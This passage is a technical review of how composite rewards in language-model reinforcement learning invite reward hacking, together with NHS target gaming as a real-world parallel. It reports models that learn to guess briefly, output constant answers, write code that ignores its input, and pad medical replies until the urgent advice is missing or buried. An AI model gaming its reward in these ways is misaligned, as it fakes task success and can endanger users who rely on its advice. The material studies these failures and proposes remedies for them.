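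The table gives results averaged over MATH-500, AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights but lowered the average of the three components by almost 9. A developer who judged the two runs by the composite would therefore pick the fixed-weight model, which was worse at mathematics. The adaptive run has the higher composite only if accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight. Another adaptive method, which favours the components that are improving fastest, had the highest composite, 80.7, but its accuracy of 51.2% was lower than the untrained model's.

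Most of the 23-point gain over equal fixed weights comes from avoiding the accuracy loss those weights caused. Adaptive weights gained 4.8 points over the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run trained on accuracy alone, which would show how much the other components still reduce accuracy. Each main result comes from a single run. Across the settings they tried for the adaptive method, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%. All of these settings beat equal fixed weights, but two were slightly below the untrained model.

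Fixed weights that favoured accuracy helped less. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter on each of the other two goals, the model reached 45.9%. It reached 57.4% when the adaptive method used those weights only as a starting point, and 60.2% when the method kept them as a standing preference.

Equal weights don't always cause a collapse. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with adaptive ones. Yuan and colleagues also rewarded models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, as scored by a learned reward model. These three scores rose together, so there was little trade-off between them, and adaptive weights added less than one point.

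In a test of answering questions from supplied documents, citation was the easy component. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, equal weights raised the citation score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 38.9 to 71.7, while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. For example, one response gave a fluent, properly cited description of a government department but never named Rob Davies, the answer contained in the documents. Adaptive weights raised both scores, to 65.3 for correctness and 77.0 for citation.

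The method still has the GRPO problem described earlier. When no response in a group is correct and the responses differ only in format, lowering the weight on format has no effect.

### An easy action and a hard one

Li and colleagues use a small model to show why equal treatment of the components favours the easy one. The policy chooses among three actions for a single prompt. One earns nothing. The easy action, such as writing a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. The hard action, such as working the problem out, sometimes fails to earn the primary reward. The easy and hard actions each satisfy both components with probability η (eta). When the hard action doesn't satisfy both, it still earns the primary reward with probability ρ (rho).

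| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | η | η |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Let f(P, A) be the composite score for a primary result P and an auxiliary result A. The theorem concerns symmetric rules, where swapping the two results doesn't change the score, so f(1,0) = f(0,1). It also requires that one success scores more than none and that a second success never lowers the score.

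The two actions earn f(1,1) equally often, so that part of the comparison cancels. In the remaining cases, whose probability is 1 − η, the easy action always earns the score for a single success. The hard action earns it with probability ρ and otherwise earns f(0,0). The easy action's expected advantage is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

If the score is a plain sum, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action earns an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10 points and the hard one earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.01. The easy action is correct only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the hard one, but it scores 0.09 points higher because it always earns at least one point.

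Li and colleagues prove that whenever η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually gives all the probability to the easy action, even if the hard one starts far ahead. In one calculation with these values of η and ρ, the policy began with 45% of its probability on the hard action and 5% on the easy one. The hard action gained at first, so a developer who checked correctness early would have seen it improve, but after 10,235 updates the easy action had 99% of the probability.

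If the designers really valued brevity as much as correctness, the easy action would be better and training would be working as intended. If the primary component's true weight is w_P and the auxiliary component's is a smaller w_A, the result is gaming when ρ × w_P > w_A.

The theorem covers a simplified setting with three actions and a fixed ρ, whereas a language model has far more options and practice can raise ρ. The proof also doesn't limit how many updates the easy action needs to become dominant, and in one numerical case it needed a million.

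### What the collapsed models did

Li and colleagues then trained real models with correctness as the primary reward and one of four auxiliary rewards. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward was for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer. In programming, it was for a program that ran in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds. Correct solutions can be short and correct programs can run in under 60 milliseconds, but only about 5% of the mathematics problems have negative answers, and no correct program finished within 3 milliseconds. The negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards therefore imitate a flaw in the grader.

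The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, for Qwen3-4B.

| Auxiliary reward | Untrained | Correctness alone | Plain sum | Each component normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Fast program | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| Instant exit | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 |

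With the brevity reward, the model wrote only nine tokens, a guessed number in an answer template. With the negative-answer reward, a smaller Qwen model responded to every problem with a sentence that resembled reasoning, followed by a constant negative answer. On programming tasks, it wrote code that printed a constant without reading the input.

The untrained model probably ran out of room on many mathematics problems it could have solved, because its responses averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512. This is why a model that only guesses can score higher. Training on correctness alone is the fairer comparison, and adding the brevity reward lowered that score by about two thirds.

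Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, was trained on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward. Its accuracy kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 6% of that run's accuracy. When brevity replaced the negative-answer reward, accuracy collapsed early, partly recovered and then oscillated, ending at 82% of the correctness-only run's.

### Why the milder corrections failed

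In the small-model experiment described earlier, lowering the auxiliary weights only delayed the collapse. In other runs, the same weight was safe for one model but not for another. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. The brevity reward, also weighted at 0.1, made both models collapse.

The two-action model explains part of this. If no response can earn both rewards and ρ is 0.9, GRPO selects the hard action for any auxiliary weight below the primary one. At ρ = 0.5, it selects the hard action only if the auxiliary weight is below 52% of the primary weight when the hard action starts far ahead, or below 29% when the easy action does. At ρ = 0.3, if the easy action starts ahead, even an auxiliary weight of a thousandth of the primary weight is too large for GRPO to select the hard action. A training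 set includes both easy and hard problems, and the same weight has to work for all of them.

The hard action wins more easily without the division by the standard deviation, because the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight only has to be below ρ. Li and colleagues tested that version of GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed. Combining it with a small auxiliary weight is a plausible remedy.

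Normalizing each component separately did no better than the plain sum in these experiments. The theorem doesn't cover separate normalization, but in the numerical version of the model, the method can preserve the hard action if the components are compatible enough. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, this requires η above 0.18.

They also tried a constraint that rewarded the auxiliary behaviour only until half of the responses showed it. After that, the weight on this reward fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the model trained on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still finished with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222. Removing the reward that had caused the collapse did not undo it, which is direct evidence that recovery is hard. But the constraint set a minimum for brevity, so the experiment gives little evidence about a minimum for correctness.

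Scoring each response by its worse component also failed. With the brevity reward, a response had to be both correct and short to score well, so a long correct solution scored no higher than a wrong answer. The only responses left to reinforce were short ones that happened to be right, and the model again learned to guess.

The shortcuts moved the models far from their starting point, so Li and colleagues added a penalty on such movement to the plain sum and tested it at two strengths. The weaker penalty did not prevent the collapse, and one a hundred times stronger kept the models from learning much. The researchers did not report results for any strength in between.

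### Paying for extras only after a correct answer

The rule that worked makes auxiliary credit depend on the primary component. With P for correctness and A for the auxiliary result, each 0 or 1, the reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ).

Li and colleagues set λ to 1 in most experiments. A wrong answer then earns 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. If a group has no correct answer, every response scores 0 and GRPO makes no update, so training can't push the model toward short wrong answers on hard problems. Li and colleagues prove that in the two-action model this gate leads to the hard action from any starting point if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

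With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 under the gate, compared with 0.220 under the plain sum and 0.634 when trained on correctness alone. The gated model's responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than those of the correctness-only model. With the other three auxiliary rewards, the gated model's pass@4 was within one percentage point of the correctness-only model's.

The share of responses that were both correct and short was 11.8% after training on correctness alone, 20.7% with the plain sum and 33.2% with the gate. Someone who had no use for long solutions would therefore prefer the model trained with the gate, but would find even the collapsed model from the plain sum more useful than the one trained on correctness alone.

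Gated training still shortened some responses to problems that the model couldn't solve. After it, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gives short wrong answers no reward, but it doesn't penalize them more than long wrong ones. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. It stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, so the exact setting matters much less than it does for an ordinary weight.

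No experiment compares the gate directly with adaptive weights. Yuan and colleagues used a length reward that penalized only very long responses, which gives a much weaker incentive to game the score than a bonus for staying under 200 tokens. Unlike adaptive weights, the gate also removes the blind spot in groups without a correct answer.

### Choosing the primary component

Whoever designs a gate must choose which component comes first. Li and colleagues make the primary component the one whose single-reward run, described earlier, moved the model least from its starting point over 300 steps. They measure this on text written by each trained model, taking the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the text to the starting model's, averaged per token.

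The reasoning is that the starting model rarely takes these shortcuts, so a copy that learns one moves far from the original. For example, the starting model almost never answers every problem with the same negative number. The procedure selected correctness in every experiment. In programming, the auxiliary rewards moved the copies 12 to 21 times as far as correctness did.

But the measure tracks how unusual a behaviour is, not how bad it is. In the two-action model, a fully trained copy has moved a distance of −ln p, where p is the probability the starting model gave to the copy's final action. If the starting model guesses briefly 40% of the time and works problems out 5% of the time, the distances are 0.92 and 3.00, and the procedure picks brevity. The gate would then reward correctness only when the answer was short.

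One experiment suggests that real models are less exposed to this than the formula implies. About 64% of the programs that the untrained Qwen3-1.7B wrote already finished within 3 milliseconds, yet training it only to meet that time limit moved the model 16 times as far as training it on correctness did. This is possible because a behaviour that meets a common condition can still be very unusual.

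A component that training can't change poses a simpler problem. If every response already has perfect format, all the advantages are zero, so the copy doesn't move and format has the smallest distance. A developer would have to exclude such components first. A short trial can also miss a shortcut that appears late, as one did in the 30-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues also assume that at least one component has no shortcut.

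In mathematics and programming, a developer knows without running any trials that correctness comes first. The procedure would be most useful for a long rubric with no obvious leading criterion, but Li and colleagues trained at most three rewards together, one of which was correctness.

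## Checklists in which small points offset a missed decision

A medical rubric may have thirty criteria, and none of them alone determines whether a response is good the way a correct answer does in mathematics. The usual reward sums the scores for these criteria, so meeting one adds a fixed number of points whatever else the response gets right or wrong.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 1 point each for ten smaller items, such as explaining a medical term or listing a risk factor. Response A gives the emergency advice and meets four of the small items, so it earns 9 of 15 points, or 0.60. Response B never mentions emergency care but meets all ten small items, so it earns 10 of 15, or 0.67. The emergency advice has five times the weight of any other item but is only a third of the total. The developer would have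 to raise its weight above 10 to guarantee that the small items could never outweigh it.

When a score has only three components, an easy one such as format soon reaches its maximum, and the model can gain no more points from it. A checklist of thirty items nearly always has another unmet item, and the small ones are easy to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while a reminder to drink water requires little beyond what it already knows. A response could include both, but the model can raise its total more easily by adding small items than by learning to make the right decision.

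*Rubrics as Rewards* tells the model that writes the rubric to label a criterion essential if omitting it would invalidate the response. A weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition, because a response that omits an essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using separate policies for medicine, science, writing and dialogue. The medical rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria and came from *RubricHub* (2026), an automatically generated dataset of about 110,000 examples. Each run took 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged whether responses met each criterion. The paper repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

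The researchers evaluated the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The score on these criteria measures coverage, and published work normally reports this score. The other measure, appropriateness, uses 34 physician-written consensus criteria that the researchers kept out of training. These test whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both measures.

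On Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. In repeat runs of Qwen3-4B with saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires enough urgency without alarm, and a referral that the parent won't lose in a long text. The other requires the response to seek the missing context or give guidance for the likely scenarios. In a different case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The policy can therefore leave out the decision, as Response B did, or bury it under material that earns points.

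The size of the measured loss depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, measured an 8-point fall in appropriateness instead of 28, partly because it marked criteria as met that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more reliable, since its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, though the gap was wider on complex responses. When two judges compared the answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where its preference was stable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

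### What the reward pays for

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They did this for the plain sum and for two versions of a grouped reward, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

| Edit to the answer | Summed criteria | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
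|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points when the reward is a plain sum. A harmless paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, so the penalty for dropping the recommendation is hard to tell from noise.

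Grouping checklist items removes most of the reward for naming things but barely increases the penalty for dropping the recommendation, possibly because the untrained model's answers often failed another item in the same group and so would have had no credit to lose.

A developer can run this kind of test on any rubric, and it requires only some judging. It can't establish that training will produce the low-effort behaviour, but here the trained policies did drift in the direction the test indicated.

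### Isolating the cause

Responses had grown from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, so the researchers tested length, the obvious explanation, along with several others. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

| Reward in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
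| Summed, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Summed, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point of appropriateness. The new weights didn't help either, though they tripled the value of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if all the weights had started equal, tripling the critical ones would have given them about 38% of the total weight, and the other criteria could still outweigh them.

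Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6-luna as the evaluation judge produced a similar ranking of the eleven models, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The ranking is therefore probably not due to a quirk of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it could still reflect a quirk of the judge that supplied the training reward.

Comparisons with other training methods helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. RuscaRL, which lets the model see parts of the rubric while it practises but keeps the weighted sum, ended at 26.7. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses, ended at 66.3, well above the untrained model, with about the same HealthBench score as the best grouped reward. The examples came from RubricHub, which had kept the highest-scoring of six responses to each prompt. Choosing the best of six is much weaker optimization than 300 steps of training on the reward,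 which may be why fine-tuning did not do the same harm. But the smaller fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam, and the larger one lost 12 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness under the plain sum only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning, with appropriateness at 49.3 and coverage at 28.4. A penalty a quarter as strong worked much better with the rewritten groups, giving appropriateness of 48.0, coverage of 30.5 and answers of about 4,900 characters. This combination looks better than grouping alone for a developer who wants some coverage without ruining the advice.

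Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording gives the cleanest evidence against summing. Appropriateness recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Letting the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered 38%. Both changes also helped the larger model. But most of the loss remained, so summing can't fully explain it.

The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the plain sum, this raised appropriateness to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping did. The criterion was bound to help, because it had as much weight as an average group and covered almost exactly what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the gain suggests that part of the damage came from a goal the rubric had left out. Adding the criterion to the rewritten groups raised appropriateness to 43.1.

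### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist's criteria into two to five groups before training. In medicine, these groups follow the phases of a protocol, such as ruling out an emergency, examining the patient and deciding where the patient should go. The combined weight of a group's criteria counts toward the score only when all of them are met.

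Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy satisfies criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight, and W the weight of the whole rubric. Under a plain sum of positive criteria, raising pᵢ pays wᵢ/W per unit of probability. If the criterion belongs to a group with total weight W_k, and the policy satisfies criteria independently of one another, the return becomes

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k / W) × ∏ pⱼ,

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. A criterion therefore pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds.

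In the chest pain example, suppose the emergency advice and three small items form one group worth 8 points, and the other seven small items form a second group. Response B earns only the second group's points, so its score falls from 0.67 to 0.47. Response A earns 0.53 if its four small items include the three grouped with the emergency advice. If it misses any of those three, it scores zero despite giving the correct emergency advice.

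The formula also has a drawback, illustrated by the returns below. They assume that the policy gives the emergency advice 10% of the time and satisfies each small item 90% of the time.

| Criterion | Return under the sum | Return with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice | 0.333 | 0.389 |
| Small item in the same group | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Small item in the other group | 0.067 | 0.248 |

Small items in the same group as the neglected decision lose value, as intended, but small items in the other group become nearly four times as valuable because that group is close to complete. How well grouping works therefore depends on which criteria share a group.

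Grouped criteria can only penalize faults they cover, and no criterion in the medical rubrics prohibited burying the decision. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause. If a response meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, the group is void regardless of what else the response contains. Removing the explicit clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much results varied across seeds.

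The case for strict all-or-nothing groups is also weak. The judge reads each description and returns a single verdict, and allowing it four levels of credit gave almost the same appropriateness, 36.3. Merging everything into one group gave 36.9, but with lower coverage. With one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight responses received identical rewards, so GRPO could not learn from those sets. In all these successful variants, no criterion earns points by itself.

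Even after ProRubric groups a rubric's criteria, points from other groups can still offset a missed decision. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which ProRubric turns into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A response that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 174 of 233 points, or about 0.75. The emergency group also fails if the response doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, so a response that gives otherwise good emergency advice can lose all 59 points over a minor omission.

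ProRubric's answer to the parent of the feverish baby met both physician criteria in 5,277 characters, but its medical answers still averaged 9,800 characters. It scored 36.8 on appropriateness, almost 11 points above the plain sum and 17 below the untrained model. On Qwen3-8B it scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 before training. The researchers consider this a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the specific requirements. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric over the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

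Across seven benchmarks in the four domains, ProRubric averaged 46.9 on the smaller model, compared with 45.6 for the plain sum. ProRubric did slightly worse than the plain sum on ResearchQA, where users want a broad survey of the literature, so a long list of relevant points is a good answer.

### Why medicine collapsed and writing did not

To compare domains, the researchers used four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user's situation, leaving out repetition and unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated two of the pre-training edits in every domain. All figures below are for the plain sum.

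| Domain | Change in appropriateness after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

A response can satisfy many medical criteria just by mentioning something, so the policy can collect points without any analysis. A science criterion may instead require the response to derive a threshold energy, and naming the concept earns no points. Science policies' answers still became less appropriate, because correct but unrequested material earned points, and they also became repetitive.

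This explains why medicine did worst, but not why writing improved. Extra substance raised the reward nearly as much in writing as in medicine, and adding it to the untrained model's answers made them more redundant. The researchers suggest that trained writing policies may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it, but when they tested placement, it made little difference to the reward.

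The task may matter more. Someone who asks for a story may welcome a fuller one, whereas a parent with a sick baby needs a decision quickly. Writing also started with the lowest appropriateness score, 38.9, so it had the most room to improve. No experiment separates these possibilities. The rubrics also differ in length, averaging 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains.

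### Other evidence on summed rubrics

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, an early sign of the problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* then found the same reversal in medicine with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a panel of three judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The paper attributes this to what the rubrics leave out, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded the avoidance of errors or unwanted content.

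Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Eat Your Precision* by also measuring precision, the share of sentences in a response that are both necessary and correct. Under the usual sum, coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7% while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the trained model beat the untrained one in only 3.1% of comparisons. Adding general criteria for necessity and correctness to the checklist raised the win rate to 4.3%, and giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid raised it to 8.5%. The two added criteria probably carried too little weight in a long checklist to matter, unlike the heavily weighted criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

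What worked was to combine precision P and coverage C as equals, outside the checklist, with the harmonic mean:

reward = 2PC / (P + C).

Under the harmonic mean, a response with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5. The model trained with the harmonic mean beat the untrained one in 68% of comparisons and kept most of the coverage gain, with coverage at 32.5%. When Ryu and colleagues used the simple average instead, precision was slightly higher but coverage fell to 26.2%, because a high score on one goal could offset a low score on the other. Both the missing goal and the rule for combining scores therefore affected the results.

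The evidence on strict conditions is mixed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that make sense only if another one holds, such as credit for using evidence, which depends on the facts being right. Cancelling the dependent credit completely when the prerequisite failed gave 54.6 on a HealthBench subset, worse than the plain sum's 56.7. Reducing the credit according to how likely the prerequisite was to hold gave 62.9. For example, a criterion that the judge considers 90% likely to hold keeps only about 25% if its strong prerequisite is 10% likely to hold. They argue that hard conditions are brittle when judges make mistakes. But the test used a HealthBench score, which didn't measure whether the advice became more appropriate.

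*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training models to follow instructions, one for the fraction of criteria met and one given only for meeting all of them. The fractional reward led to a score of 53.6 and the all-or-nothing reward to 58.1, while a mixture of the two scored in between. But the benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

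Other designs still add up the points but restrict when the total counts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of the criteria.

Summed rubrics can also improve quality. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a reward equal to the fraction of ten criteria that a plan satisfied. In a study, 25 machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. Each criterion was supposed to describe something a valid plan must have, and the experts rated 84% of them as necessary. A criterion also counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, so a plan had to meet several conditions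 at once to earn each point.

The researchers had seen plans grow much longer in early experiments, so they penalized any plan over 750 words. They also stopped training at step 100, shortly before a stronger judge's scores began to diverge from the training reward. Even so, the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons. Goel and colleagues attribute the extra complexity to the training judge, which was poor at recognizing wasted cost and effort.

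*Autorubric* (2026) found no upward trend in response length when it trained a model on prompts with about seven expert criteria each, and results on eight of nine instruction types in another benchmark stayed level or improved. But the run lasted only 50 batches and barely changed the model, so it may have ended before any gaming could develop.

Some other reported successes are hard to interpret because they measure coverage. *RubricHub* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model surpassed GPT-5 on HealthBench after rubric training, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the same benchmark rose while the advice got worse. Evaluators have started to correct for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult cases, a 4,100-character answer loses about 16 points out of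 100. This reduces how much padding can raise the score, but the test with shorter answers suggests that a similar penalty in training wouldn't restore the missing judgment.

Some research on better aggregation even treats the number of satisfied criteria as the correct measure of a response's quality. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tests its method by how often it ranks responses in order of that number. By that standard, Response B, which satisfies ten criteria, is better than Response A, which satisfies five but tells the user to get emergency care.

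## What happens around thresholds

Under a summed rubric, satisfying one more criterion adds the same amount to the reward no matter how many criteria the response already satisfies. Many institutions instead make the reward jump at certain scores, called thresholds. LEED, for example, certified buildings with 40 points but not those with 39. Effort near a threshold is therefore rewarded far more than effort elsewhere.

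Suppose a school receives a bonus for each pupil who scores at least 200 on a test. Luck affects the result, so a pupil's score varies around an expected score, μ, with a standard deviation of 10. Each extra point of expected score then raises the chance of passing by about

φ((200 − μ) / 10) / 10,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

| Expected score | Chance of passing | Gain from one more point (percentage points) |
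|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 180 | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| 190 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 210 | 84% | 2.4 |
| 220 | 98% | 0.5 |

Raising a pupil's expected score by one point is worth seven times as much to the school at 200 as at 180, and about ninety times as much as at 170. If the bonus depended on the average score, a point would be worth the same for every pupil. The less luck affects the result, the more the payoff concentrates on pupils close to the pass mark.

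Once an optimizer safely meets a threshold on one component, it has no reason to improve that component further. If the threshold is on the composite score, the optimizer can reach it by improving whichever component is easiest to raise. For example, in Medicare Advantage, a system of private health plans for older Americans, plans earn a bonus when their overall rating reaches four stars. Even a minimum score that a designer sets to protect one component creates a new threshold.

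### Star ratings in the English health service

Each year from 2001 to 2005, the English government rated National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, from zero to three stars. The rating depended on a few key targets and a longer list of indicators called the balanced scorecard (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Trusts with three stars got public praise and more autonomy. The health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

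Ambulance trusts joined the system in 2002. Their hardest key target was to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Under the 2004–05 rules, a trust that reached 64% got six penalty points, enough to leave it with no stars. At 65% it got two points, and at 75% none. Improving from 75% to 88%, the best result that year, made no difference.

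Each call also had its own threshold. An ambulance that arrived after eight minutes and one second missed the target, just like one that took thirteen minutes. The government wanted fast responses because it estimated that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 with heart attacks each year, but arriving sooner still helps patients after eight minutes have passed.

The table shows how many trusts met each standard. There were 32 trusts in the first year, before the ratings covered ambulances, and 31 afterwards.

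| Standard | Role in the rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Mostly scorecard | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

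Category A responses improved most at the eight-minute target. The lowest result among trusts rose from 42% to 68%, so by the final year no trust was below the 65% it needed to avoid the heavier penalty. Meanwhile, fewer trusts met the scorecard target for less urgent calls, but that target changed during the last year, so the final figure is hard to compare with earlier ones.

Trusts may have moved ambulances from less urgent calls to category A calls, but the totals aren't enough to establish that. The scorecard target may have had so little effect because it counted less toward the rating. Another possible reason is that, until the final year, trusts couldn't know in advance what result they needed on it, since that depended on how other trusts performed.

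### Gaming the health targets

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their recorded response times to under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also varied from less than 10% to more than 50%, far more than differences between their patients are likely to explain.

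Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Waiting times clustered at that limit, though less sharply than ambulance response times did at eight minutes. Clustering alone doesn't prove gaming, since a nurse might reasonably hurry along a patient who has already waited three and a half hours. But Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when their performance counted. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept the ambulance crews from answering other emergency calls.

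The appointment targets covered new patients but not those returning for treatment. One hospital met its target for first appointments with eye specialists by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to clinical incident reports, 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, which Bevan and Hood think is probably an underestimate. The hospital did see new patients sooner, but it took the time from returning patients, who didn't count toward the target.

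### What the ratings achieved

The ratings also produced large gains that weaker systems did not. England and Wales set the same eight-minute target for 2001, and a Welsh audit found that using English definitions would have changed the number of category A calls by only 0.6%. Wales published its results but didn't rank them publicly. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

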